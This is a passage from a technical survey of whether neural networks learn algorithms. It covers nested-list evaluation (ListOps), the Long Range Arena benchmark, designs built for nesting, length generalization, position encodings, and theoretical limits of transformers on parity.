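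Nangia and Bowman also compared the models' trees using the F1 score, which is 100 for identical trees. Trees from RL-SPINN's best run scored 71.1 against the correct ones, but other runs scored as low as 18.5. When trees from separate runs of the same model were compared, the F1 was 30.8 for RL-SPINN and 32.3 for ST-Gumbel, hardly more than the 30.1 for random trees. The models had not learned any consistent way of parsing, so their success on language inference could not have come from learning a grammar.

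A model can also get the right ListOps answer from a wrong parse. In one of Nangia and Bowman's examples, RL-SPINN grouped three SM (sum modulo 10) operations wrongly and still answered 7, which was correct. Regrouping a sum doesn't change its value, so [SM 1 [SM 2 3 ] 4 ] and [SM 1 2 3 4 ] are both 0. The same holds for a MAX inside a MAX and a MIN inside a MIN.

### The longer version

*Long Range Arena* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2020) included ListOps as one of six tasks in a benchmark for transformers on long inputs. It used expressions of up to about 2,000 tokens to compare the standard transformer with ten variants. Most of the variants replace full attention, whose computation grows with the square of the input length, with a method that needs less computation.

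No network did well. The standard transformer scored 36.4 percent, and the best variant, the Reformer, scored 37.3. Seven of the eleven networks scored between 33.7 and 37.3 percent, and the other four between 15.8 and 18.0. Tay and colleagues took the gap between these scores and random chance as proof that "models are indeed learning the task", and suggested that some designs handle hierarchical data better than others.

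Whether 37 percent reflects any handling of hierarchy depends on what a network could score without it. The first token of an expression names the outermost operation and is already a good clue to the answer, because the largest of several random digits is often 9 and the smallest is often 0. Nangia and Bowman nevertheless wrote that they knew of no reasonably effective strategy very different from correct parsing.

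To calculate how much this helps, suppose that in an idealized dataset the outermost list of each expression has five arguments, whose values are independent random digits, and that each operation is outermost in a quarter of the expressions. Three strategies then score as follows.

| Strategy | MAX | MIN | MED | SM | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer 9 | 41% | 0% | 1% | 10% | 13% |
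| Read only the first operation and give its likeliest result | 41% | 41% | 18% | 10% | 28% |
| Apply the first operation to the plain digits in its list, skipping two inner lists | 67% | 67% | 53% | 10% | 49% |

The first entry is the chance that at least one of five random digits is a 9, or 1 − 0.9⁵. The first operation predicts the answer better in longer lists. With ten arguments, that chance rises to 65 percent, always answering 9 scores 19 percent, and answering from the first operation alone scores 42 percent. In a real expression, some arguments are the values of inner MAX and MIN lists, which makes 0 and 9 even more common.

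Both groups of scores fit these strategies. The lower group, at 16 to 18 percent, is about what a constant answer would score. A study by Lu and colleagues, which used the same ListOps dataset, provides some independent evidence for this. Their frozen 12-layer LSTM with random weights learned almost nothing, scoring 11.7 percent on handwritten digits and 10.8 percent on photographs, two tasks with ten possible answers each. It scored 16.2 percent on ListOps, so always giving the most common answer probably scores about 16 percent on this version of the task, compared with 10 percent for random guessing.

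The upper group scores between 28 and 42 percent, the accuracies a model would get from the first operation alone in lists of five and ten arguments, respectively. Full attention gives direct access to the first token. The fully trained LSTM in Lu and colleagues' study had to carry that token across hundreds of steps and scored 17.1 percent. A transformer whose tokens attend only to their neighbors scored 15.8 percent in the benchmark. The Performer and the Linear Transformer scored 18.0 and 16.1 percent. Both replace the softmax weights with formulas that take less computation, which may make it hard to concentrate attention on a single token.

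One could test this conjecture by keeping the first operation of each expression and replacing everything after it. A network that relied only on the first token would give the same answers.

For each task, Tay and colleagues calculated the average distance between a token and the tokens it attends to in their best standard transformer. The distance was rather high on every task, which they took as a sign that the tasks require information from far away. But a network that only looked up the first token of a long expression would also produce large distances.

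Shorter expressions are easier. *Opening the Black Box* (2023) trained BERT, a transformer pretrained on text, on 98,000 expressions of 200 to 400 tokens, and BERT scored 61.6 percent. On the full benchmark, *Efficiently Modeling Long Sequences with Structured State Spaces* reported the best results at the time on every task, using a design related to recurrent networks.

However, networks can score higher on the benchmark without long-range computation. *On the locality bias and results in the Long Range Arena* (2025) found that networks combining only small neighborhoods of tokens came close to the best results, and called for a redesign of the benchmark. In ListOps, a small neighborhood is enough to evaluate a short innermost list such as [MIN 8 6 ], which can improve a network's guess about the whole expression even if it doesn't complete the chain of steps.

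### Missing brackets

Lu and colleagues took their ListOps data from the Long Range Arena. Their released code, *universal-computation*, contains two steps that damage the expressions before they reach the network.

The loading function cuts every input after 512 tokens by default, and the code that calls it never changes that limit. An expression with more than 512 remaining tokens loses its end, which often includes arguments of the outermost list.

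The other step removes the brackets. The code splits each expression into tokens with a tool from TensorFlow, Google's machine learning library, and leaves the tool on its default settings. TensorFlow's *tfds.deprecated.text.Tokenizer*, the documentation page for the tool, states that by default it drops every character that is not a letter or a digit. Losing the opening brackets does no harm, because the name of an operation already marks the start of its list. Without closing brackets, nothing marks where a list ends:

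- [MAX 2 [MIN 4 7 ] 9 ] has the value 9.
- [MAX 2 [MIN 4 7 9 ] ] has the value 4.

Without their brackets, [MAX 2 [MIN 4 7] 9] and [MAX 2 [MIN 4 7 9]] both become MAX 2 MIN 4 7 9, although the first equals 9 and the second equals 4. No procedure given only the stripped text can answer both correctly, so no algorithm could score 100 percent on a dataset that contains many such cases.

Lu and colleagues' description of the experiment agrees with the released code, which pads short inputs to full length and drops the brackets. They write that the network received 512 tokens with 15 possible values, which matches ten digits, four operations and one value for padding. The count alone doesn't prove that the brackets were dropped, because ten digits, four operations fused with their opening brackets, and a closing bracket also make 15 if padding isn't counted.

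Anyone who runs the code trains on damaged expressions. The published scores very likely came from the same procedure, since the numbers match, though Lu and colleagues could have used a different version for the paper. If they used the same one, the frozen language model's score of 38.4 percent is weak evidence about whether GPT-2's layers can evaluate nested lists. Its lead over the frozen transformer with random weights, which scored 34.3 percent, is also weak evidence, because both networks received expressions that had lost their structure. Lu and colleagues compared these scores with 38 percent for a fully trained transformer, a figure they took from the benchmark.

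It is less clear whether Tay and colleagues' own 2020 results have the same fault. Later papers that use the benchmark describe inputs that include brackets. *LapMerge* (2026), which uses the preprocessing released with the benchmark, lists brackets in the vocabulary. *The Good, The Efficient and the Inductive Biases* (2024) follows another widely used version, with 17 possible token values, which combines each operation and its opening bracket into one token. It also pads the expressions to 2,048 tokens instead of cutting them at 512. Every input in these versions has a correct answer, so scores on them are a poor comparison for the 38.4 percent.

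### Networks built for nesting

Several later models were designed to work out which tokens belong together, the step at which the latent tree models failed. One is Ordered Memory, which *Syntactic Inductive Biases for Deep Learning Methods* (Shen, 2022) describes and tests on ListOps. It has a row of memory slots that work much like the list of running values in the example above. At each new token, a learned parser determines how much of the memory is now complete, and the network then combines the completed parts from the bottom up.

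Shen also trained Ordered Memory on logical formulas without supplying the correct trees. Separate training runs produced different trees, as they had for RL-SPINN and ST-Gumbel. But the trees Shen shows were all valid orders for computing the right result, so this variation is more acceptable than random disagreement would be.

Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *The Neural Data Router*, asked why ordinary transformers so rarely find such a procedure. They argued that to evaluate nested expressions, a transformer must have the same operations available at every step, which it can achieve by sharing weights across layers. It must also have at least as many layers as the expression has levels of nesting. Each layer must leave unchanged any token that is not yet due to be processed. And each token should attend to its closest match, such as the nearest operation, rather than to every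 match in the input.

The first two requirements need no new parts. For the third, Csordás and colleagues added a gate that computes a number between 0 and 1 for each component of a token's vector:

$$h_{\text{new}} = g \odot u + (1-g)\odot h$$

Here $h$ is the old vector, $u$ is the vector the layer would normally produce, $g$ is the gate, and $\odot$ multiplies component by component. When $g$ is 0, the token keeps its old vector. Training starts with the gate almost closed, so layers copy by default.

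For the fourth requirement they replaced softmax. Each token $j$ receives a probability $P_{ij}$ of matching what token $i$ is looking for, and the attention weight is

$$A_{ij}=P_{ij}\prod_{k\ \text{closer to}\ i}(1-P_{ik})$$

The product is close to 0 whenever a nearer token matches. If the nearest token and a more distant one both have a match probability of 0.9, the nearest receives a weight of 0.9 and the other at most 0.09. Adding more distant tokens therefore does not reduce the weight on a nearby match, whereas with softmax it would.

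Csordás and colleagues tested networks on expressions deeper than those in training, which is much harder than testing on new examples of the same depth. For nested sums and products modulo 10, they trained on depths up to 5 and tested on depths 7 and 8. All the networks they compared did well at the training depths, but only the Neural Data Router came close to perfect at the greater depths, with 98 percent accuracy. It was also nearly perfect on a variant of ListOps that they built to test generalization across depths. Deeper expressions still require more layers, so a network with a fixed number of layers cannot evaluate expressions of every depth.

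Two related designs, the continuous recursive neural network (CRvNN) and beam-tree recursion, build a tree without being given the correct one. Both use probabilities to represent the order in which to combine tokens. According to Ito, Puri and colleagues (2026) in *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations*, these models and the Neural Data Router generalize strongly but imperfectly to longer inputs.

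### One level of nesting per pass

Ito and colleagues gave up flexibility to get exactness. Their network is a single transformer layer that runs again and again on its own output. Each pass evaluates the most deeply nested lists and replaces them with their values, so an expression of depth 3 takes three passes. For the earlier example, in the round brackets they use:

| Pass | Expression before the pass | Deepest list | Value |
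|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (SM 3 (MAX 2 (MIN 8 6) 4) 5) | (MIN 8 6) | 6 |
| 2 | (SM 3 (MAX 2 6 4) 5) | (MAX 2 6 4) | 6 |
| 3 | (SM 3 6 5) | (SM 3 6 5) | 4 |

The network finds the deepest lists by keeping a running total from left to right, adding 1 at each opening bracket and subtracting 1 at each closing bracket. It makes a second count from right to left so that a closing bracket also counts as part of its list. The tokens with the highest total belong to the deepest lists, and the network blocks attention to all other tokens.

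Inside a list, attention sums the digits' vectors at the operation's position. The sum preserves how many times each digit occurs but not their order, which none of the four operations depends on. A small feedforward network turns these counts into the result. The other tokens in the list become zeros, and tokens outside it stay unchanged. The process stops when no brackets remain.

The feedforward network is a lookup table. Ito and colleagues allowed at most three arguments per list. Ignoring order and allowing repeats, there are 55 ways to choose two digits and 220 ways to choose three, so with four operations the table needs about 1,100 entries. Training examples of depth 1 and 2 can cover all of them. A deeper expression then requires only more passes through the same table.

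Nine of ten training runs on ListOps reached an exact solution, starting from random weights and using only expressions of depth 1 and 2. Ito and colleagues tested these solutions on 100 expressions at each depth from 3 to 30, the longest with 41,389 tokens, and every answer was correct. The network has 4,416 trainable parameters.

Zero errors in 2,800 tests means the failure rate on expressions like these is probably below about 0.1 percent. The design is stronger evidence than the test. Ito and colleagues proved that a version with weights set by hand correctly evaluates Boolean expressions, built from AND, OR and NOT, at any depth. They also found that training recovered exactly the bracket-counting weights they had set by hand. The proof does not cover ListOps, but the same level-by-level argument applies if the bracket counts are exact and every entry in the table is right. Someone could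 check all 1,100 entries.

The same training does not produce this result in a more ordinary network. Ito and colleagues trained a standard transformer that also repeats one layer, using the same brackets and shallow examples. They tried three ways of encoding positions, with five training runs each, and only one run per encoding reached at least 95 percent at both training depths. On ListOps, these three runs scored 97 to 100 percent at depth 2, 37 to 43 percent at depth 3, and 7 to 12 percent at depth 10, where random guessing would score 10 percent. Ito and colleagues gave these transformers the correct number of passes at test time, whereas their own network has to compute it. CRvNN, which has about 500 times as many parameters as that network, fell from 67 percent at depth 3 to 17 percent at depth 10.

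Much of the algorithm was therefore built into the design before training began, including the running totals, the choice of the highest total, the rule for stopping and the instruction to leave other tokens alone. The network still had to learn which tokens to count as brackets, which tokens should attend to which, and the table of results. It did learn the algorithm in the sense that it gave correct answers at depths it had not seen in training, but the design left few other procedures for it to learn.

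The framework also limits what the network can do. It needs an explicit bracket around every list, so it could not have worked on the stripped expressions in Lu and colleagues' code. Limiting lists to three arguments keeps the table small; allowing up to ten would require more than 700,000 entries. The method also relies on operations whose results don't depend on argument order and on lists that the network can evaluate independently. Ito and colleagues note that it does not directly handle long addition, where a carry can pass from the first column to the last.

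## Testing on longer inputs than in training

Ito and colleagues' ListOps network was convincing partly because it trained on expressions of depth 1 and 2 but still gave correct answers at depth 30. Researchers test length in a similar way, by training a network on inputs up to a certain length, testing it on longer ones, and plotting its accuracy against length. Exact-match accuracy is the most demanding measure, though many studies report per-token accuracy instead.

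A lookup table fails on inputs longer than those in training because it has no entries for them. A rule about fixed positions fails too. In the bit XOR task, the two bits to be XORed were always five places apart in training. A network that had learned to look five places back would score 100 percent on five-bit strings but pair the wrong bits on six-bit strings, where the distance is six. *A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention* (2026) therefore calls length generalization "a sharp probe" of whether a transformer has learned an algorithm or a length-specific shortcut.

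A network that does well on inputs somewhat longer than those in training may still fail on much longer ones. Vasylenko and colleagues trained small transformers on 64-token inputs to do associative recall, which means finding the values stored with given keys. With ordinary softmax attention, the network got 97.8 percent of test cases entirely right at 4,096 tokens, 64 times the training length. It scored 80.2 percent at 256 times the training length and 3.0 percent at 1,024 times, or 65,536 tokens. *Parallelizable Neural Turing Machines* (2026) reports a similar pattern for networks with an external memory. They were nearly perfect just beyond the training lengths but became unstable past length 40, and many runs of the parallel version dropped to zero between lengths 70 and 120.

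Even a network that follows the right procedure can become less accurate on longer inputs, because small numerical errors add up with every step. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, gave this explanation for slight declines at greater lengths in networks that otherwise generalized well. They trained on lengths 1 to 40 and tested on lengths 41 to 500, a design that many later studies copied. They regard success on this test as "strong evidence" that a network has learned the correct algorithm, but they do not claim that it would work at arbitrary lengths, since they tested only up to length 500 and did not extract the procedures from the networks.

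### Copying, reversing and sorting

Vasylenko and colleagues also trained transformers to copy, reverse and sort sequences of 64 tokens. They compared softmax with a form of sparse attention, which can give a token a weight of exactly zero. The table gives exact-match accuracy.

| Task | Attention | Length 64 (training) | 128 | 256 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | softmax | 100% | 100% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
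| Copying | sparse | 100% | 100% | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| Reversing | softmax | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reversing | sparse | 100% | 99.8% | 96.4% | 56.7% |
| Sorting | softmax | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Sorting | sparse | 100% | 100% | 79.7% | 0% |

Scores on inputs of the training length do not distinguish a network that can copy inputs eight times that long from one that cannot sort inputs twice that long.

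One proposed cause of such failures is that softmax spreads attention over more and more tokens as the input grows. The sparse method replaces softmax with a formula that has a cutoff:

$$p_i=\big[\max(0,\ \tfrac12 z_i-\tau)\big]^2$$

Here $z_i$ is the match score of token $i$, $p_i$ is its attention weight, and $\tau$ is the threshold that makes the weights add up to 1. Suppose again that the sought token has a match score of 5 and every other token scores 0. Then $\tau$ is 1.5, the sought token gets a weight of (2.5 − 1.5)² = 1, and the others get 0. These weights are the same with ten other tokens or a thousand, whereas with softmax the sought token's weight would shrink as tokens were added. The version in the table also multiplies the match scores by a factor that changes with input length. Training sets this factor separately for each attention head, one of several lookups that a layer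 performs in parallel.

Both versions used the same position codes, so the gains on reversing and sorting come from the attention formula. Spreading attention cannot fully explain the failures on longer inputs, because sparse attention still failed to sort 512 tokens and made almost no difference on copying. At 64 times the training length, softmax copied 85.5 percent of sequences correctly and sparse attention copied 86.6 percent.

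### Matching memory to the task

Delétang and colleagues trained 20,910 networks on 15 tasks to test whether formal language theory predicts which designs generalize to longer inputs. The theory, which goes back to the linguist Noam Chomsky, ranks problems by the memory a machine needs to solve them. Parity needs only a fixed number of internal states. Reversing a string of any length requires a stack, which gives access only to the most recently added item. Duplicating a string requires a tape, which gives access to every item. Delétang and colleagues therefore tested a simple recurrent network (RNN) on its own, with a stack, and with a tape, alongside an LSTM and a transformer.

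| Task | RNN | RNN with stack | RNN with tape | LSTM | Transformer | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 52.0% | 50% |
| Reversing | 62.0% | 100% | 100% | 60.9% | 62.3% | 50% |
| Duplicating | 50.3% | 52.8% | 100% | 57.6% | 52.8% | 50% |
| Binary addition | 50.3% | 52.7% | 100% | 55.5% | 54.3% | 50% |
| Sorting digits 1 to 5 | 27.9% | 78.1% | 70.7% | 99.3% | 91.9% | 20% |

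The recurrent networks mostly performed as the theory predicted, and each kind of memory made new tasks solvable. Transformers did not fit the ranking. They failed on parity, one of the simplest tasks, but did well on sorting, which needs only a count of how often each digit occurs.

These figures are per-token accuracies, averaged over all test lengths, for the best of ten training runs with different random starting weights. Delétang and colleagues counted 90 percent or more as success, which is lenient. At the average test length of about 270 tokens, a network with 99.3 percent per-token accuracy would get only about 15 percent of outputs entirely correct if its errors were independent. The best run also shows what a design can learn, but not how often training produces that result.

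### Parity and the running XOR

Parity is the clearest example of what a test on longer strings can reveal. The one-bit tally procedure starts with a tally of 0 and XORs it with each bit in turn. For the string 10110, the tally goes 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tally before | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Input bit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Tally after | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

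The procedure has only four rules, one for each combination of tally and input bit, and processing short strings uses all of them. A network that has learned these rules from short strings therefore needs no others for long ones. The procedure suits recurrent networks, which apply the same step at every token. Delétang and colleagues found that the internal states of an RNN trained on parity fell into four clusters, one for each combination of the tally and the last bit.

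Transformers process all the bits of a string together, and they can solve parity on short strings with a shortcut that Chi, Rudnicky and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer Working Memory Enables Regular Language Reasoning And Natural Language Length Extrapolation*, call naive summation. The network adds up the 1s and then decides whether the total is odd. That decision has to be right for every possible total, but training covers only the totals that occur in short strings. A longer string can have a total that the network was never trained to classify.

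Chi and colleagues supported this account by changing the share of 1s. Their transformer classified 99.6 percent of 40-bit strings correctly when half the bits were 1s on average, but only 77.2 percent when 90 percent were. The strings were the same length, but their totals were new, averaging 36, which a random 40-bit string reaches or exceeds about once in 11 million cases. When 10 percent of the bits were 1s, accuracy stayed at 98.4 percent, probably because small totals are common in shorter training strings. On strings of 41 to 500 bits, accuracy was 50.3 percent even when half the bits were 1s on average.

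A network can also fail on parity at the length it was trained on. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) trained transformers on strings of eight bits, of which there are only 256. With 65,536 training examples, accuracy on those same examples was between 49.7 and 59.1 percent across five runs. Because the networks failed even on such short strings, Altabaa and colleagues attribute the failure to the training process rather than to a limit on what transformers can compute. Chi and colleagues' network may have done better because its training strings varied in length, so it could start by learning strings of one or two bits, whereas each of these runs used a single length.

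In *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages* (2025), Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues argued that a fair test of formal language theory requires yes-or-no decisions, because the theory is about machines that accept or reject strings. They trained each network on 10,000 strings of up to 40 symbols and tested it on strings of up to 500. On parity, the average accuracy over ten runs was 56 percent for the transformer, 71 for the RNN and 90 for the LSTM. About 8 percent of the test lengths fall within the training range, so a network that made no errors up to length 40 and guessed beyond it would score about 54 percent, close to the transformer's average.

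Butoi and colleagues also tested what each design could achieve with some help. They used strings of up to 80 symbols to guide training and decide when to stop it, then reported the best of 40 networks. On parity, the RNN and LSTM reached 100 percent and the transformer reached 60 percent. An RNN can therefore represent the right solution, and its average of 71 percent reflects how often training found it.

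Whether a paper reports average or best runs can reverse a ranking. On the task of checking whether a string's first and last bits match, Butoi and colleagues reported average accuracies of 99 percent for the transformer and 60 percent for the RNN. In Delétang and colleagues' best runs, the transformer reached 96.4 percent and the RNN 100 percent. All the designs reached 100 percent in Butoi and colleagues' best runs.

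### Finding the next bit

A transformer can also follow the running XOR step by step if it writes out each tally before giving the answer. Such written intermediate steps are called a scratchpad. This removes the need to process the whole string in a fixed number of layers, but the model still has to find the right input bit at each step. Ebrahimi, Panchal and Memisevic (2024), in *Your Context Is Not an Array*, tested whether this lookup was the obstacle. They took a pretrained language model with 560 million weights, trained it further on strings of 10 to 20 bits, and tested it on up to 60. For the string 10110, the formats look like this, with the tallies in bold and arbitrary words as markers:

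| Format | Sequence |
|---|---|
| Standard | 1 0 1 1 0 : **1 1 0 1 1** |
| Interleaved | 1 **1** 0 **1** 1 **0** 1 **1** 0 **1** |
| Matching markers | cat 1 dog 0 sun 1 map 1 pen 0 : cat **1** dog **1** sun **0** map **1** pen **1** |

In the standard format, the model must find the input bit whose position in the string corresponds to the tally it is about to write. On longer strings, the model did little better with this format than without a scratchpad. In the interleaved format, the two bits it needs are always the last two tokens, and the model generalized perfectly. The matching markers, which leave the bits far apart but let the model find each one by searching for an earlier copy of the same word, worked equally well. Two other pretrained models, which encode positions differently, gave similar results.

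The attention patterns matched these scores. Ebrahimi and colleagues gave a 40-bit string to models trained on strings of at most 20 bits. Without markers, attention to the current bit became scrambled right after the 20th output. With markers, it stayed on the correct bits almost perfectly. The models had access to every input bit in both cases.

Ebrahimi and colleagues also tried markers that did not work as unique labels. They used the same symbol everywhere, different words for the two copies of each position, and a repeating cycle of ten color names. None of these gave length generalization. Consecutive numbers failed too, because a model trained on the labels 1 to 20 has never used 21. The XOR operation is the same in all the formats, so learning it was probably not the difficult part.

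When Ebrahimi and colleagues started from random weights instead of a pretrained model, the markers no longer helped. The researchers suggest that the model must first find the matching word and then read the bit next to it, and that pretraining on ordinary text teaches it to read the neighboring token at any length. Replacing the word markers with numbers at test time also lowered accuracy, so the lookup depended partly on which words served as markers.

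### Position codes as a cause

In the standard format, the model needs position codes to find the right bit, but training doesn't cover the codes for positions beyond the training length. With learned codes like GPT-2's, the vector for position 41 keeps its random starting values if no training input had more than 40 tokens. Codes computed from a formula aren't random, but the network still hasn't seen the ones for later positions. Relative codes describe the distance between two tokens instead of their places in the input, but longer inputs contain longer distances than the network saw in training.

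On the reversal task, Delétang and colleagues found that activity in the transformer's first layer looked similar for strings of 40 and 50 tokens but completely different for strings of 150. According to *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (2024), researchers have attributed failures on longer inputs mainly to position codes. If they are right, a transformer that fails beyond its training length may have learned the correct operations and fail only because it cannot process the position codes it receives.

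Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Randomized Positional Encodings Boost Length Generalization of Transformers* by changing only the position codes. They still trained on strings of at most 40 tokens, but gave each string a random set of positions between 1 and 2,048, in increasing order. A four-token string might receive positions 17, 390, 1,204 and 1,951. This let the network train on large position values without processing long strings. The table shows average per-token accuracy on lengths 41 to 500 for relative codes, from the best of several runs.

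| Task | Standard codes | Randomized codes |
|---|---|---|
| Filling in one missing bit in a repeated string | 54.0% | 100% |
| Reversing | 58.3% | 95.1% |
| Duplicating | 51.7% | 75.1% |
| Binary addition | 54.3% | 64.5% |
| Parity | 51.8% | 52.2% |

The position codes were clearly the main obstacle on filling in the missing bit and reversing. They explain part of the failure on duplicating, little of it on addition, and almost none on parity. The parity result makes sense, because parity does not depend on the order of the bits, and a transformer with no position codes scored 51.9 percent on it.

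The randomized method requires choosing a maximum position in advance, well above the length of the longest test input. *Position Encoding with Random Float Sampling Enhances Length Generalization of Transformers* (Shimizu, Taniguchi and Matsuo, 2026) extends the method by drawing positions from a continuous range instead of a fixed list of whole numbers.

Longer inputs contain new positions and also put related tokens farther apart. Nevermann and Gros (2026), in *Distance generalization in transformers*, separated these two changes by keeping every input at 256 tokens, so all the test positions had occurred in training. Their transformers had to copy ten tokens after a delay, which ranged from 15 to 25 in training. Accuracy fell at delays outside that range, because the networks had learned to copy across particular distances. The transformer without explicit position codes did best. The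 worst one used rotary codes, which are common in large language models and rotate each token's vector by an angle that grows with its position.

Theoretical results are more favorable to rotary codes. *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026) finds that on a task that only requires selecting a token by its position, the rule learned with rotary codes extends exactly to longer inputs, while the rule learned with absolute position codes holds only within the training range. Even with rotary codes, accuracy declines as inputs get longer because attention spreads over more tokens.

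Altabaa and colleagues looked for a position code that works across tasks and found none. They trained transformers of three sizes, with nine kinds of position code, on inputs of size 8 to 32 and tested them on inputs up to size 256. The best code differed from task to task. On the task of tracking brackets nested to any depth, only one combination of model size and code succeeded, in one of five runs.

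Scores on inputs longer than those in training are weak evidence about what a transformer design can learn, because changing the position encoding or output format sometimes restores the right answers. They are still good evidence about the particular network tested. A network that reverses 40 tokens correctly but fails on 100 has not learned to reverse strings of arbitrary length, whichever part is at fault.

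### Shortcuts that fit the training data

A third proposed cause is that several procedures may give the right answer on every training example, and nothing in the training data favors the one that also works on longer inputs. Naive summation for parity is one example. Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, found another by training two-layer transformers to sort lists of 16 different numbers. The networks saw the same training data in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights, and all reached 100 percent accuracy.

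Gatmiry and colleagues then removed the second attention layer from each trained network. Some networks kept perfect accuracy, so they were sorting with one attention layer. The others fell to about zero accuracy, so they needed both. The networks that used both layers sorted longer lists almost perfectly, while those that used only one did not.

Closely spaced numbers caused the difference. In one experiment, Gatmiry and colleagues used numbers from 1 to 512. In that range, 16 random numbers lie about 30 apart on average, and 256 lie only about 2 apart. Lists with small gaps are therefore rare at the training length but common at longer lengths. The one-layer networks could not sort even short lists of consecutive integers in random order. This flaw was already present at the training length, but random tests almost never exposed it until the lists got longer.

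Using more layers did not always help. On the related task of finding the smallest number in a list, the networks that relied on one attention layer generalized better.

### Building the procedure into the network

Chi and colleagues designed a transformer called RegularGPT to rule out the summation shortcut for parity. In its simplest version, attention in each layer combines only two pieces of information at a time. For the string 10110100, the first layer takes the XOR of neighboring pairs and produces 1, 0, 1, 0. The second layer combines these into 1, 1, and the third gives the answer, 0. Every layer uses the same weights, and longer strings pass through more layers. A 40-bit string needs six layers and a 500-bit string needs nine. The network never has to classify a total it did not see in training, because it only combines two bits at a time.

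RegularGPT was trained on parity with inputs of up to 40 bits and tested on inputs of 41 to 500 bits. It scored 100 percent in all three training runs, while an ordinary transformer averaged 50.1 percent. Changing the share of 1s did not affect RegularGPT's accuracy. When Chi and colleagues let each layer combine three pieces at once instead of two, the best run still scored 100 percent, but the average fell to 88.7 percent. On arithmetic modulo 5, a harder task, the average was 82.6 percent with pairs and 20.5 percent, about the same as guessing, with groups of three.

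Pert, Alrajeh and Russo (2026), in *Length Generalization with Log-Depth Recurrent Units*, kept the pairwise structure but replaced attention with a learned operation that merges two vectors into one. They designed it to be approximately associative, so (a∘b)∘c gives nearly the same result as a∘(b∘c). An exactly associative operation gives the same answer whether a network works from left to right or merges pairs in parallel. For 500 tokens, merging in parallel takes about nine rounds, while a recurrent network takes 500 steps.

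Pert and colleagues trained this network on lengths 1 to 40 and tested it on 512 strings at each length from 41 to 500. It answered every test string correctly on 18 of 21 tasks, including parity, where two transformer variants scored 49.9 percent. One of those variants used randomized rotary codes, so the newer position codes did not fix the transformer's failure on parity. The network's accuracy on ListOps still fell on longer expressions.

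The three remaining tasks were to check brackets nested up to 6, 8 or 12 levels deep, and the network scored 98.5, 98.1 and 96.0 percent on them. Pert and colleagues traced the errors to the short training strings, which rarely contained some of the combinations of partial results that the network must merge in longer strings. Training on strings of up to 60 tokens raised accuracy on the six-level task to 100 percent, and training on strings of up to 100 tokens raised it to at least 99.9 percent on the other two. Parity has only four such combinations, and they all occur in strings of two or three bits.

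## Theory: what a transformer can compute and what it tends to learn

Ordinary transformers failed on parity beyond their training length in almost every experiment above. The experiments alone do not show why. Perhaps no setting of the weights computes parity at every length, or perhaps a suitable setting exists and training does not find it. Perfect scores are just as ambiguous, because they can be mistaken for evidence of three different claims:

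- An algorithm is representable by a network design if some setting of the weights computes it.
- It is learnable if training can reach such a setting.
- A particular network has learned it if that network's own weights compute it.

Proofs mostly concern what is representable. Experiments with many training runs concern what is learnable. A score is evidence about one network.

### Why one bit barely moves the answer

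Changing any single bit of a string reverses its parity. Hahn (2019) used this in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* to prove two limits on transformers whose layers and weights stay fixed as the strings get longer.

Hahn showed that transformers with hard attention, a simplified form in which each attention head at each position reads only the token with the highest attention score, cannot compute parity on long enough strings. The proof fixes a small share of the input bits so that they attract the first layer's attention, which leaves each head at each position able to read only a few of the other bits. After repeating this for each layer, the network's output depends on at most a constant number of unfixed bits, however long the string is. A long enough string therefore has an unfixed bit that doesn't affect the output. Flipping that bit changes the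 parity but not the output, so the network is wrong on one of the two strings.

Hard attention can still solve some tasks in which the answer can depend on any bit. For example, it can check whether a string consists only of 1s by using one lookup to search for a 0. Hahn's method does not apply to this task because fixing a single bit to 0 determines the answer, whereas parity cannot be determined until every bit is known.

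Real transformers use softmax, which spreads attention over all tokens. For these, Hahn also assumed that the network's functions are smooth, so that a small change in a vector causes a proportionally small change in the output. If all match scores lie between −A and A, no token among n can receive a weight above

$$\frac{e^{2A}}{n-1}$$

With A = 2 and 100,000 tokens, that is about 0.05 percent. Changing one bit therefore changes the average computed at any other position by an amount proportional to 1/n. The next layer averages these small changes and adds another small share of the large change at the altered position, so the total remains proportional to 1/n. After a fixed number of layers, the final vector has hardly changed.

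Two long strings that differ in one bit therefore get nearly the same output, although their correct answers are opposite. The network's confidence in the right answer falls toward chance as the strings get longer.

Hahn did not prove that a softmax transformer must answer wrongly. Proving limits for softmax attention as strong as those for hard attention would settle a major open problem in computational complexity. Hahn's result is also consistent with the fact that, for any maximum input length, some transformer computes parity exactly, though its layers, heads or weights may have to grow with that maximum.

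### A transformer that recognizes parity

Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, wrote down the weights of a two-layer transformer that classifies strings of every length correctly. It puts a start token at position 0 and uses the fact that a string with k 1s has odd parity exactly when position k is an odd position. For 10110, k is 3:

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
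|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | start | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Equal to k? | no | no | no | yes | no | no |
| Odd? | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes |

The first attention layer gives every token the same weight. With n tokens, counting the start token, it computes k/n, the share of tokens that are 1s. Each position's vector also contains i/n, its own place as a share of the length. The first feedforward layer combines these numbers to mark position k:

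$$\tfrac1n\big[\max(0,k-i+1)-2\max(0,k-i)+\max(0,k-i-1)\big]$$

This equals 1/n when i = k and 0 at every other position. In the second layer, one attention head gives more weight to odd positions and another to even ones, and the network subtracts the second head's output from the first's. The difference is positive when k is odd and negative when k is even.

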